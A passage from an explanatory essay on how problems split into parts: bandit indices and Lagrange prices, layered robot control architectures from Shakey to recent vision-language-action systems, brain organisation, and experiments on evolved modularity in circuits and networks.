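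$$\tfrac12(14-G_1)=1,\qquad \tfrac15(18-G_2)=1.$$

The indices are 12 and 13, so the agent should open the second box first. If it could open only one, the first would be better, with an expected value of 11 compared with 10.6. But because it can open the other box if the result is disappointing, starting with the second box has an expected value of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for starting with the first.

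### Why one number is enough

Weber (1992) gave an intuitive proof in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*. In it, the agent pays a fee for each step it spends on a project. The project's index is the highest fee at which the agent would agree to work for at least one step, with the right to stop at any time after that. If the project goes badly and the agent would rather stop than pay, the project's owner lowers the fee to the new index and never raises it again.

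On these terms, the agent can't expect to make a profit however it divides its time, so its expected reward is at most the expected total of its fees. In the example with two projects, the fees for A are 4.84, 4.84, 1, 1 and so on, and the fee for B is always 4. Each sequence depends only on what happens in its own project, and never rises. Because earlier payments count for more, the total is largest when the agent pays the highest available fee at every step, which is what the index rule does. An agent following this rule also never abandons a project while it is worth more than its current fee, so it breaks even. Its expected reward then equals the largest possible total of fees, so no other policy can earn more.

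The proof requires idle projects to stay frozen, since otherwise the sequence of fees would depend on when the agent worked. The assumption that different projects' rewards are independent can be relaxed. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (Wang, 2023) proves the theorem under a weaker condition on the information the agent receives about the projects.

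The theorem generally fails if the agent can also choose how to carry out each project. Suppose the agent may take the first box unopened, and the box is worth 7 on average. If the agent has no other prize, taking the box unopened is better than opening it, by 7 to 6. If it already has a prize worth 10, opening the box is better, by 11 to 7. The agent can't choose between the two by considering the box alone, because the better choice depends on what else is available.

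### Putting a price on attention

Gittins's theorem requires that a project stay unchanged while the agent isn't working on it, but computers can fail while unattended. Peter Whittle studied such *restless* projects in 1988. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis later proved that finding the optimal policy for them is PSPACE-hard, which makes an efficient exact method very unlikely. Whittle relaxed the limit on the agent's attention. Instead of allowing one reboot at every step, he required only that reboots average one per step. The agent can enforce this average by subtracting a suitable fixed amount from its reward for each reboot.

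The price on eggs that coordinated the two chefs is an example of a *Lagrange multiplier*. Suppose two managers share five hours of the administrator's time. Spending $x$ hours on the first manager's task is worth $8\sqrt{x}$, and spending $y$ hours on the second manager's is worth $4\sqrt{y}$. If each hour costs $\lambda$, and we add back the value of the five hours at that price, the problem becomes

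$$\max_x\,(8\sqrt{x}-\lambda x)+\max_y\,(4\sqrt{y}-\lambda y)+5\lambda.$$

Given the price, each manager can solve one part alone. At a price of 1, one manager would buy 16 hours and the other 4, far more than are available. At a price of 2, they buy 4 hours and 1 hour, which uses up the budget and yields 20 points. The interface consists of the price sent to the managers and the number of hours they request in return.

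At any price, the formula also gives an upper limit on what any division of the five hours can achieve. With the managers' best choices filled in, it equals $20/\lambda+5\lambda$. At $\lambda=2$ this is 20, exactly what the managers earn, so no other division of the hours can do better.

Prices can fail when decisions are all-or-nothing, as they did when each chef needed six eggs for a cake. Suppose that one job takes two hours and is worth 8, another takes five hours and is worth 15, and a job left unfinished is worth nothing. The best use of five hours is the long job. But the short job is worth buying at any price below 4 per hour, and the long one only at prices below 3, so no price selects the long job alone. The lowest upper limit, at a price of 3, is

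$$(8-3\times2)+(15-3\times5)+3\times5=17,$$

which leaves a gap of 2 points above the best that the managers can really achieve.

The figure of 17 is the answer to a different problem, in which the budget has to balance only on average. If both jobs came up every day, the administrator could do the short one daily and the long one on three days out of five. This would take an average of five hours a day and earn $8+9=17$. Rounding also matters less when each decision is a small part of the whole. With five jobs of each kind and 25 hours to share, the administrator can do all five short jobs and three long ones for 85 points, which is five times 17, so the gap disappears.

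Whittle turned the price into an index. For each state of a machine, he asked what price would make the agent indifferent between attending to it and leaving it alone. (This works only if raising the price never makes it worthwhile to attend in a state where it wasn't before.) Take a computer without links to others that earns 1 per step while it works, fails after each step with probability $q$, and then stays down until someone reboots it. The price that makes a reboot just worthwhile is the expected discounted reward from the next step until the next failure:

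$$\lambda=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-q)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, this index is 4.74 for a reliable computer with $q=0.1$ and 1.64 for an unreliable one with $q=0.5$. Under Whittle's rule, the administrator should therefore reboot the reliable one first when both are down. The administrator always attends to the machines with the highest indices, which stays within the real limit at every step but is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

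### How good the price is

*Multi-agent Markov Entanglement* (Chen and Peng, 2025) reviews the evidence on how much error this introduces. Later work on restless projects showed that the error per machine shrinks to zero as the number of machines grows, which supports Whittle's rule for large systems. But Adelman and Mersereau (2008) found that in the wider class of problems whose parts share resources, the error from using prices to split the value can be arbitrarily large.

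Chen and Peng ask when the value of a fixed policy splits exactly into a sum with one term per machine. For two machines A and B, they prove that it does so for every reward of that form if and only if the joint transition matrix can be written as

$$P_{AB}=\sum_j x_j\,P_A^{(j)}\otimes P_B^{(j)},\qquad \sum_j x_j=1.$$

Each term describes two machines that change independently, and the weights $x_j$ may be negative. The machines need not be independent overall. Suppose the administrator tosses a coin at each step to decide which of two computers to reboot. Exactly one gets rebooted, so the computers are not independent, but the matrix is an equal mixture of "reboot A, leave B" and "leave A, reboot B". The value therefore splits into a part for each computer, and one can evaluate each computer as if it had its own coin.

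If the administrator instead reboots A whenever it has failed and B otherwise, the value no longer splits, because the chance that B works at the next step depends on the condition of A. In any mixture of the required form, that chance depends only on the condition of B. The ring does not have the required form even without an administrator, because each computer's next condition depends on its neighbour's.

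For policies that don't meet the condition, Chen and Peng bound the error by the distance to the nearest matrix that does. For a widely used class of index policies, the total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of machines. Going from 100 machines to 10,000 therefore raises the limit on the total error tenfold but lowers the limit per machine to a tenth. This result is about how accurately one can evaluate a given policy, so it doesn't show that the policy is good.

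### Keeping the systems separate

*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) drops the value function. In one example, a honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend without dying of thirst. Separate models track its position, its hydration and the tasks it has completed. An *affordance function* connects these models by giving the probability that an action in a certain place triggers a change in another model, such as drinking at the lake raising the hydration level. The completed tasks affect movement only by switching its mode, for instance when the animal picks up a key and can then pass a locked door.

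The badger has goals and constraints in place of rewards. Let $g(x,a)$ be the probability that an action achieves the goal and $c(x,a)$ the probability that it violates no constraint. The best chance of eventually reaching the goal safely from position $x$ then satisfies

$$\kappa(x)=\max_a\Big[g(x,a)\,c(x,a)+\big(1-g(x,a)\big)\,c(x,a)\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,\kappa(x')\Big].$$

The first term covers success now, and the second covers continuing safely and succeeding later. Ringstrom and Schrater derive similar equations for where and when a routine ends, in success or in failure. The agent can then chain routines by summing over the places and times where one could end and the next begin.

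Suppose the badger follows a routine for walking to the lake. It arrives after four steps with probability 0.7, after six steps with probability 0.2, and otherwise falls on the way. Its hydration drops by one point per step, and it dies at zero. If it starts with five points, it reaches the lake alive with probability 0.7, and if it starts with eight, with probability 0.9. When the starting hydration changes, the agent needs to recalculate only the hydration, because the record of the walk stays the same. The interface between the two systems is the time the walk takes.

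Ringstrom and Schrater argue that maximising reward works against this kind of reuse, because a value function over all the systems together becomes outdated when the reward or any one system changes. This is a good objection to storing a single value for everything, but a weaker one to using rewards at all, since successor features also let an agent keep its predictions when its reward changes. A drawback of Ringstrom and Schrater's own criterion is that it maximises the chance of success first and uses time only to break ties, so it prefers a route that succeeds with probability 0.91 after 500 steps to one with probability 0.90 after five.

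The method also assumes that the agent already has a correct model of each system and of the connections between them. Even then, routines that are each best for one system may not be best for the whole when combined. Suppose a steeper path always takes four steps but ends in a fall with probability 0.2. Judged on the map alone, it is worse than the usual walk, because it succeeds with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9. But for a badger with five points of hydration, the usual walk succeeds with probability only 0.7, so the steeper path is better. To find this out, the agent has to plan its route and its hydration together, or keep several routines for the same walk and compare them each time.

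## Robots and brains: stages of processing or layers of behaviour

A robot walking to a lake has to see the ground and keep its balance while it works out the route. Engineers have divided this work into stages, in which the robot senses its surroundings, builds a model of them, makes a plan and carries it out. They have also divided it into layers of complete behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and exploring, each with its own path from sensing to action.

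### Planning on a snapshot

Shakey, a robot developed at the Stanford Research Institute between 1966 and 1972, moved through a few rooms containing large, plain blocks. Its software worked in stages. It turned camera images into a list of facts about the rooms, searched for a sequence of actions that would achieve a goal, such as moving a block to another room, and then carried out the sequence. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes this *sense-plan-act* approach as dominant until the mid-1980s.

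The stages have small interfaces. The planner receives a description of the world, and the executor receives a list of actions. This division resembles the one in the separation principle, but that theorem assumes that the agent updates its estimate and chooses a new action at every step, whereas a sense-plan-act robot plans from a single snapshot. If it plans for 30 seconds, a person walking at 1 metre per second may be 30 metres from where the plan assumes.

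An action can also turn out differently from what the planner predicted, and the robot then performs the remaining steps in the wrong place. Gat recalls researchers having to chase their robots to press the emergency stop button. Shakey's software compared results with the plan and could make a new plan, so information didn't flow strictly one way. But it couldn't correct a mistake faster than it could sense its surroundings and replan.

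### Stacking complete behaviours

Rodney Brooks instead divided the problem into layers of behaviour. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) sets out eight levels of competence. The lowest is avoiding touching anything, followed by wandering, exploring and building maps, and the highest is reasoning about how objects behave. The designer builds and tests a complete robot for the lowest level, then adds a layer for the next without altering the existing one.

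Brooks's robot had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Its bottom layer treated every detected object as a force pushing the robot away, added up the forces, and turned the robot in the resulting direction if the total was large enough. Another part of that layer stopped the robot if something was straight ahead. The second layer picked a new heading every ten seconds or so, adjusted it for the same forces, and sent the result to the motors in place of the bottom layer's command. Brooks called this replacement *suppression*. If the second layer sent nothing, the bottom layer's commands reached the motors.

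With only the bottom layer, the robot found an open space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. With a partly finished third layer, it headed for the farthest point it could detect and went around people who stepped in front of it. Sometimes faulty readings led it to choose a point beyond a wall, and it stopped until the third layer detected that it was idle and started a new search. At the time of the paper, it had run for several hours without a collision, although the people around it had deliberately moved slowly.

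A robot divided into stages of processing can't move until every stage works, whereas Brooks had a working robot after the first layer. His layers also didn't have to agree on a single model of the world. He offered a rule that applies to any division: if an interface is becoming as complex as the parts it connects, the designer should rethink either the interface or the division.

His own design soon ran into trouble when judged by that rule. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who found that even small changes to a low-level behaviour required redesigning the whole controller. Although the lower layers didn't depend on the higher ones, the higher layers inserted their commands into the lower layers' internal wiring and so depended on it. Hartley also found that nearly the same situation could call for different actions depending on context. A robot at a doorway should go in if it is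 still looking for a drinks can and turn for home if it has one.

By 1991 Brooks was arguing that such robots needed no central model, because they could sense the world directly. This avoids acting on an outdated model, but it makes the robot depend on its current sensor readings. Sonar pulses can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return, so the robot fails to detect the wall. It may then hit the wall unless it remembers where the wall is. The most ambitious robot of this kind, Herbert, searched offices for drinks cans. Gat reports that there is no record of it ever completing the whole task without a fault.

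### Three groups, three layers

The small robot Tooth, finished in 1989, collected foam cups and carried them to a light. It had two 8-bit processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each, and it ran dozens of trials without failing. Its higher layers gave the lower ones inputs or advice instead of overriding their results. Gat admits that Herbert had the harder task. The comparison also isn't neutral, because Gat developed one of the systems that followed Tooth.

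Giving the robot Tooth a different task meant rewriting its program. Around 1991, three groups solved this problem in much the same way. Each used a *controller* that links sensors directly to motors, a slow *deliberator* that plans, and a *sequencer* between them that selects the controller's next behaviour. The controller might follow a wall while the sequencer waits for a door to appear and the deliberator plans which rooms to visit. The robot can change behaviour several times before the deliberator finishes, so planning no longer delays everything else.

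Gat argues that three is the right number of layers because each handles a different kind of information. The controller keeps almost no record, the sequencer keeps a record of what has happened, and the deliberator predicts what will happen. Each layer can then leave out details it can't track reliably. The controller also has to detect and report its own failures, which is easier than never failing and lets the layers above repair the plan.

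Gat says only that the three groups worked "more or less independently", and they shared too much for this to be a good example of a convergent factoring. His own sequencer built on a system by James Firby, whose 1989 thesis already described three layers, and another group later adopted Firby's system too. Jonathan Connell's sequencer grew out of Brooks's architecture. All three groups also knew how the earlier robots had failed, and their computers were similarly slow.

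### Deriving a planner and a tracker

These designs came from experience. In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) try to derive layers from a single problem. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Synthesizing Dynamics-Aware Trajectories for Underactuated Robotic Systems*, Srikanthan, Yang and colleagues (2023) work through the step that separates planning from tracking.

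Let $u$ be the robot's whole sequence of motor commands and $F(u)$ the trajectory $x$ that they produce. The trajectory must stay within an allowed region $\mathcal{R}$, which excludes obstacles. The robot wants a trajectory with a low task cost $C$ that doesn't take too much effort:

$$\min_{u}\ C(x)+\lVert u\rVert^2\qquad\text{subject to}\quad x=F(u),\quad x\in\mathcal{R}.$$

The first step is to introduce a copy $r$ of the trajectory $x$. The task cost and the allowed region now apply to $r$, the physics applies to $x$, and the new constraint $r=x$ keeps the problem equivalent to the original.

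The second step is to relax that constraint. The two trajectories may differ, but the difference adds a penalty of $\rho\lVert r-x\rVert^2$ to the cost. Grouping the terms gives

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \Big[\,C(r)+g(r)\,\Big],\qquad g(r)=\min_{u}\ \lVert u\rVert^2+\rho\,\lVert r-F(u)\rVert^2.$$

The inner problem is to find the commands that best follow a given reference trajectory $r$, which is the job of a tracking controller. The outer problem is to choose the reference, which is the job of a planner. The planner needs only $g$, the *tracking penalty* for following any reference it might choose, and no longer needs the equations of motion.

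Suppose a cart starts at 0, and one push $u$ moves it to position $u$. The task cost is the squared distance from 10. Solving the problem whole means minimising $(u-10)^2+u^2$, so the best push is 5, for a cost of 50. In the divided version, the best tracker given a reference $r$ applies a push of $\rho r/(1+\rho)$, and the tracking penalty is $\rho r^2/(1+\rho)$. The table gives the results, with the cost calculated from the cart's actual final position.

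| Penalty weight $\rho$ | Planned position | Actual position | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 55.6 |
| 9 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 50.1 |
| 99 | 5.03 | 4.97 | 50.0 |

With $\rho=9$, the division loses about 0.1 points. But if the planner leaves out $g$, it plans to reach 10. The tracker then uses a lot of effort to move the cart to 9, and the cost is 82. So most of the loss comes from a planner that doesn't account for the tracker, and very little from the division itself.

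A Lagrange multiplier can remove the remaining loss. If the planner's score falls by 10 points for each unit of distance it requests and the tracker's score rises by 10 points for each unit it delivers, both choose 5, and the copy and the original agree exactly. *Augmented Lagrangian Methods as Layered Control Architectures* (2023) adjusts such multipliers step by step and obtains optimal controllers with this layered form. For nonlinear systems, it reports good experimental results but leaves a proof of convergence to future work.

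There is rarely a formula for $g$ on a real robot, so Srikanthan and colleagues run an existing tracker on many easy and difficult references, record the cost of each, and train a neural network to predict it. Their planner can use any tracker, even one whose inner workings are unknown, but a new tracker requires a new $g$. They report that planning became faster and the trajectories easier to follow for a simulated unicycle and for a quadrotor drone. *Why Change Your Controller When You Can Change Your Planner* (2024) applies the derivation to quadrotors subject to air drag. *Coordinating Planning and Tracking in Layered Control Policies via Actor-Critic Learning* (2024) learns the tracker as well as its cost, along with a network that takes the place of the prices.

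### How good the tracker has to be

Besides the average cost, the planner needs a bound on how far the robot may stray from its path. In an example from Matni and colleagues, a wheeled robot in a square room with coordinates from $-1$ to 1 must visit a circle in the centre and then the top right corner. A decision layer divides the room into a grid of 196 cells and lists the cells to pass through, a planner draws a smooth path through them, and a tracker drives the wheels. If the tracker can keep the robot within 0.05 of the path in each direction, the planner can prevent collisions with the walls by keeping the path at least 0.05 away from them.

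Because of this margin, the planner treats any gap narrower than 0.1 as closed, although a controller that handled planning and driving together might get through. This makes little difference in an open room, but it could rule out the only route through a cluttered one.

Matni and colleagues also give a condition on speed. The planner issues safe velocities, under which the distance to the nearest obstacle shrinks at a relative rate of at most $\alpha$. The tracker's velocity error shrinks at rate $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\alpha$, and the robot starts with an error of $e$ and at least

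$$\frac{M e}{\lambda-\alpha}$$

of clearance, it never hits anything. The constant $M$ allows for errors that grow briefly before they shrink. With $M=1$, $\alpha=1$ per second and an initial error of 0.4 metres per second, a tracker with $\lambda=5$ needs 10 centimetres of clearance, and one with $\lambda=2$ needs 40. A tracker no faster than the planner's own rate has no guarantee at any distance.

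Given a fast tracker, the planner can largely ignore the robot's body. The same safe velocities kept both a drone and a four-legged robot clear of obstacles, although the two machines move very differently. This is better evidence that the division is natural than the success of any single robot. Still, the layers need to share some responsibility for safety. When a four-legged robot had to cross stepping stones, it made 140 steps without a miss if both layers enforced correct foot placement. It missed five times when only the fast layer did and six times when only the planner did.

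The derivation doesn't show that this is the only good division. Matni and colleagues describe their relaxations as design choices that are "by no means unique", and they have no method for deciding how many layers there should be or what should pass between them.

### Steering through bumps and bends

A mountain biker also has a slow task and a fast one. The rider can see a bend early enough to respond precisely, but has to react quickly to a bump, which arrives without warning. Matni and colleagues adapt a model that Yorie Nakahira and colleagues built to explain why a nervous system would use different nerves for the two tasks.

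A bundle of nerve fibres with a fixed cross-section can contain a few thick fibres, which carry signals quickly, or many thin ones, which are slower but carry more detail. The model therefore assumes that the bits $R$ that a nerve carries per step are proportional to its delay $T$. Suppose the rider's distance from the trail stays the same unless a bump or a correction changes it. Measured in units of the largest bump, the smallest worst-case error from bumps is then

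$$T+\frac{1}{2^R-1}.$$

The first term comes from the delay and the second from the coarseness of the correction. If the rider sees a bend early enough, the delay doesn't matter and the error is only $\delta/(2^R-1)$, where $\delta$ is the size of the largest change of direction.

Let a fast nerve have a delay of 2 steps and carry 1 bit per step, and let a slow one have a delay of 10 steps and carry 5 bits. If $\delta=5$ and the rider sees each bend at least 10 steps ahead, the worst-case errors are:

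| Nerve for bumps | Nerve for bends | Error from bumps | Error from bends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Slow | 3 | 0.16 | 3.16 |
| Fast | Fast | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Slow | Slow | 10.03 | 0.16 | 10.19 |

The right pair of nerves does well overall, even though neither nerve does well at both jobs. Nakahira and colleagues call this a *diversity-enabled sweet spot*. Real nerves fit this pattern. The optic nerve has about a million fibres with an average diameter of 0.64 micrometres, while the nerve that reports head movements for stabilising the eyes has about 20,000 fibres averaging 2.88 micrometres.

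Nakahira and colleagues' *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019; journal version 2021) tested its model on people with a driving game. Players turned a steering wheel to keep a cursor on a winding trail while bumps jolted the wheel. One experiment examined how the responses to bumps and bends interact. The errors from the two sources added, as the model predicts, so handling bumps didn't noticeably disturb the handling of bends. In another experiment, the researchers delayed the wheel's signals or made them coarser, as a substitute for changing the players' nerves.

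Additive errors show that the two tasks hardly interfere, but they don't prove that the brain has two separate controllers. A single linear controller's response to a bump and a bend together would also be the sum of its responses to each. The difference between the nerves is better evidence for two paths, though the model covers just one simple task.

### The brain as a sandwich

A common picture of the mind has the same stages as Shakey, with perception first, then thought, then action. In 1998 the philosopher Susan Hurley called it the "classical sandwich", with perception and action as the bread and thought as the filling. She objected that perception and action depend on each other continuously, both because of feedback inside the brain and because every movement changes what the senses receive. She suggested that the mind instead consists of layers, each running from sensing to movement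 for a particular kind of task, much like the layers in Brooks's robots.

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek reached a similar view by considering evolution. The earliest animals needed only simple feedback loops, such as one that kept them moving until they reached food. Evolution could extend and specialise these loops, but the animal had to keep functioning throughout, so it couldn't be rebuilt from scratch as a series of processing stages. Cisek therefore expects the brain to be divided by type of interaction, such as fleeing, reaching and grasping. In his account, the regions that guide movement prepare several possible actions at once. These actions compete, and other regions, including those that register value, influence which one wins.

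The best-known recordings supporting the idea that the brain prepares movements while still choosing between them come from an experiment that Cisek and John Kalaska published in 2005. Monkeys saw a red and a blue target in different directions, and learned only later, from a coloured cue, which one to reach for. While they waited, cells in the premotor cortex, which prepares arm movements, were active for both directions. After the cue, activity for the correct reach grew and activity for the other faded. If the brain finished deciding before it prepared a movement, these cells should have been quiet until the cue. Michael Shadlen and William Newsome had earlier found something similar for eye movements. When monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting and answered by looking at a target, cells in a parietal region involved in directing the eyes became gradually more active as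 the evidence built up.

But early activity in movement areas rules out only a strict sandwich. A brain could still work in stages but save time by passing on partial results before each stage has finished. The recordings are also harder to interpret than they appear. If a monkey prepares the left reach on half the trials and the right reach on the other half, averaging over trials makes it look as if the monkey prepared both at once. Brian Dekleva and colleagues examined single trials of a two-target task in 2018 and found that the premotor cortex represented one reach at a time. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues switched off the parietal region in monkeys that were judging moving dots, and the monkeys' judgements hardly changed. The activity there may therefore reflect a decision that other regions make.

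Other experiments show that monkeys can choose without choosing a movement. Joshua Gold and Shadlen (2003) had monkeys judge moving dots before they could know which eye movement would give the answer. The monkeys could still judge the dots, but the developing judgement no longer influenced their eye-movement commands. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys different amounts of two juices, and found cells in the orbitofrontal cortex whose activity tracked the value of the juice wherever it appeared on the screen and whichever way the monkey had to look. Cisek can reply that most natural choices are between actions the animal could take immediately, and that his account also allows for competition at more abstract levels.

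The evidence seems to favour a mixture. When the possible movements are known, choosing and preparing overlap. When they aren't, the brain can choose an answer or a good before it chooses a movement. Neither finding contradicts the separation principle, which describes the structure of the problem, not how the brain is organised. Hurley's point about movement matters for the principle only where actions change how much the agent can sense, as with the sensor that a push could switch off.

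*Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* argues that cortical and deeper brain regions also constrain each other, at different speeds, so no region simply commands another. The planner and tracker constrain each other too, since the reference passes down to the tracker and the tracking penalty passes back up to the planner. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* adds that isolated, simple tasks can hide what is hard about controlling a body, and that attempts to produce more varied behaviour have pushed AI research back towards hierarchies. An experiment in which a monkey makes one of two movements may therefore reveal little about how its brain organises a morning of foraging.

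### Robots that run at two speeds

Several robot systems from 2025 pair a large, slow network with a small or specialised fast one. The slow part is a *vision-language model*, which takes in camera images and a written instruction such as "put the apple in the bowl". The fast part turns the vision-language model's output into motor commands. Examples include Nvidia's *GR00T N1* (2025), a model for humanoid robots; Helix, from the robot company Figure; and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics.

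| System | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| *GR00T N1* | 1.34 billion parameters, 10 updates per second | 120 actions per second |
| Helix | 7 billion parameters, 7 to 9 updates per second | 80 million parameters, 200 actions per second |
| Gemini Robotics | On remote servers, responds in under 0.16 seconds | On the robot, 50 actions per second |

A robot can perform many actions per second and still react more slowly than that rate suggests. Gemini Robotics generates its actions in batches and takes about a quarter of a second to turn an image into movement. During that time, the robot carries out about 12 actions that the model generated before it received the image.

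These systems resemble the three-layer robots of 1991, but their interface is different. Matni's planner sends a trajectory, which an engineer can read and check against the walls. In Helix, the slow part sends a list of numbers whose meaning is set during training, which adjusts both parts together to reduce errors in the final movements. This is called *end-to-end* training, so a system with two parts can still count as end to end. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) includes Nvidia's GR00T project in what it describes as a convergence on end-to-end policies. With a learned interface, nobody can replace one part without retraining, or at least testing, the other.

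Without the split, control can be slow. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, used one vision-language model for everything, and its largest version, with 55 billion parameters, could produce only one to three actions per second. That is fast enough to move a block but far too slow to recover from a stumble. π0.5, a later system from Physical Intelligence (2025), first uses its model to name the next subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then uses the same model, with some extra parameters for movement, to produce the actions. It makes these decisions in the same order as a split system, but without running two networks separately.

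This pattern comes partly from the problem and partly from limited hardware. A robot's balance can fail within a fraction of a second, while its instructions may stay the same for minutes, whoever designs it. Rereading the instructions 200 times per second is wasteful on limited hardware. On a fast enough computer, one large network could do so, and the separation by speed might disappear.

Where designers divided the system depended more on what they had available. Companies had already trained vision-language models on text and images from the internet, while recordings of robot movements are scarce. The natural shortcut was to attach a part for movement to a finished model, as Nvidia did with its Eagle-2 model. Nvidia and Figure both call the slow part "System 2" and the fast part "System 1", but these labels come from the psychology of human thought that Daniel Kahneman popularised, so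 their agreement isn't independent evidence.

The systems also differ in how much each part does. Helix's slow part has almost 90 times as many parameters as its fast part. In GR00T N1, which has 2.2 billion parameters, the vision-language model is only about one and a half times as large as the rest. In January 2026 Figure added a third network beneath Helix's other two. It updates 1,000 times per second to keep the body balanced. A fair test would be to train a single network and a pair on the same data, and run both on hardware fast enough for every part to update at the highest rate. If the pair still did better, the division would be useful for more than saving computation.

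## Evolved circuits and trained networks: when the solver divides too

Engineers decided where to divide those robot systems. Organisms also tend to have separate parts, although nobody designed them. In *Evolution of Modularity*, a summary of a chapter by the biologist Uri Alon, Wentworth mentions protein subunits that keep working when fused to other proteins, and genes that biologists can manipulate to turn a fly's antennae into legs. Simulated evolution usually produces circuits that are much less clearly divided. Nadav Kashtan and Alon investigated why in 2005.

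### Two goals with the same parts

Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Each circuit received four bits, and circuits that gave more correct answers left more copies, with random changes to their wiring. The two goals were

$$G_1=(x\ \text{XOR}\ y)\ \text{AND}\ (z\ \text{XOR}\ w),\qquad G_2=(x\ \text{XOR}\ y)\ \text{OR}\ (z\ \text{XOR}\ w),$$

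where XOR is true when two bits differ. An engineer would build one part to compare $x$ with $y$, another to compare $z$ with $w$, and a few gates to join the answers. Each comparison takes four NAND gates, and the join takes two for AND or three for OR, so this circuit can change goals by rewiring only its last few gates.

When Kashtan and Alon kept the first goal fixed, they got correct circuits that had no separate part for each comparison. When they alternated the goals every 20 generations, the circuits developed a part for each comparison, and each switch mainly changed how the outputs of those parts were combined.

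To measure this, they divided each circuit into groups of gates and counted the connections. If the circuit has $L$ connections, $l_s$ of them inside group $s$, and the gates in that group have $d_s$ connection ends between them, the modularity is

$$Q=\sum_s\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right].$$

The first term is the share of connections that lie inside the group. The second is the share we would expect if the same connection ends were joined at random. On the earlier map of two rooms and a door, the best grouping puts the door with either room and gives $Q=0.43$. Putting two back squares from each room in one group and all the other squares in a second group gives $Q=-0.08$.

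Even random networks have a $Q$ above zero under their best grouping, because a search always finds some accidental clusters. Kashtan and Alon therefore rescaled the measure:

$$Q_m=\frac{Q-Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\text{rand}}}.$$

Here $Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the average for random networks with comparable connections, and $Q_{\max}$ is the highest value such a network could have. The circuits evolved for a fixed goal averaged about 0.1, and those evolved under alternating goals averaged about 0.5.

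A circuit without clear modules can need fewer gates than a modular one. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* evolved circuits to check that $x$ equals $y$ and $w$ equals $z$. The evolved circuit in its example had no clear modules and used 11 gates, the fewest possible. Counting NAND gates shows that a circuit that makes each comparison separately and then combines the two one-bit answers needs at least 12. Under a single goal, selection for small circuits therefore works against modularity. The same paper obtained modular circuits without changing the goal over time, by giving neighbouring populations different goals with shared parts and letting some populations go extinct.

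### Why switching can untangle a solution

In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) reduced the effect to a model they could solve exactly. To illustrate the basic idea with two weights, suppose a system receives two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and outputs $av_1+bv_2$. Its first goal is to output 1 when the inputs are $(1,1)$, so any weights with $a+b=1$ will do. With a slight penalty on $a^2+b^2$, the weights settle at $a=b=\tfrac12$, so the output depends on both inputs.

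The second goal is to output 1 when the inputs are $(1,-1)$, which requires $a-b=1$. The nearest weights that achieve this are $a=1$ and $b=0$. These also satisfy the first goal, so later switches require no further change. The output now depends only on the first input, which neither goal alone would have caused.

Wentworth concludes that modularity in a system evolves to match modularity in its environment. For example, an animal that moves to a new habitat may need to digest different food while breathing the same air, and its gut and lungs are separate organs. By contrast, the ribosome, which builds proteins, has had nearly the same job throughout evolution, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. Some quantitative evidence also supports the idea, since bacteria from more changeable environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks. But many traits have had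 stable functions for a long time, and nobody knows how often natural environments change one subproblem without changing the others.

### A replication that failed

The result has also been hard to reproduce. In 2022 a group at the AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, began studying what selects for modularity, with Wentworth as mentor. *Selection Theorems* (Callum McDougall, 2022) collects the group's posts. The group tried to repeat a second experiment by Kashtan and Alon, in which small neural networks took eight pixels as input and had to detect patterns in the left and right halves. One goal required a pattern in both halves, and the other required one in either half.

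The group's networks came out tangled whether or not the goal alternated, across many mutation rates, selection strategies and population sizes. But the group used a simpler method than the original for choosing parents and didn't try the logic circuits, so the failure casts more doubt on how general the effect is than on the original circuit result. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* adds to the doubt about generality. In its simulations of hosts and parasites, gene networks with alternating targets didn't become modular under any combination of parameters, even when the contest involved only half of the relevant genes.

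The camp group's plausible explanation was that a tangled network might happen to need very few changes to get from one particular goal to another. Repeatedly switching between the same two goals could select for that network, which would then be no better than any other at handling a new goal. To prevent this, the group proposed drawing goals from a large set and never repeating one. For example, a network could be shown two handwritten digits, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and have to output $aM_1+bM_2$, with new values of $a$ and $b$ every so often. The group had not run this experiment when it included it in a published list of ten for others to try. The list also included experiments with the logic circuits and with tasks where one subtask depends on the result of another.

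### Charging for connections

Modules could also appear without any change of goal, because nerve fibres take up space and energy, and long ones delay signals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested this on the same eight-pixel task in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*. They ran 50 trials that selected networks for accuracy alone and 50 that also selected for less wiring, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The wiring measure affected selection only a quarter of the time. The goal, detecting a pattern in both halves, stayed fixed for 25,000 generations.

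| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different modules | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| Units that exactly answer the left and right subproblems | 0% of trials | 39% of trials |

Perfectly accurate networks also adapted to a new goal faster with connection costs than without them. Switching from "both halves" to "either half" took a median of 3 generations with connection costs and 65 without. The reverse switch took 12 generations with them and 222.5 without.

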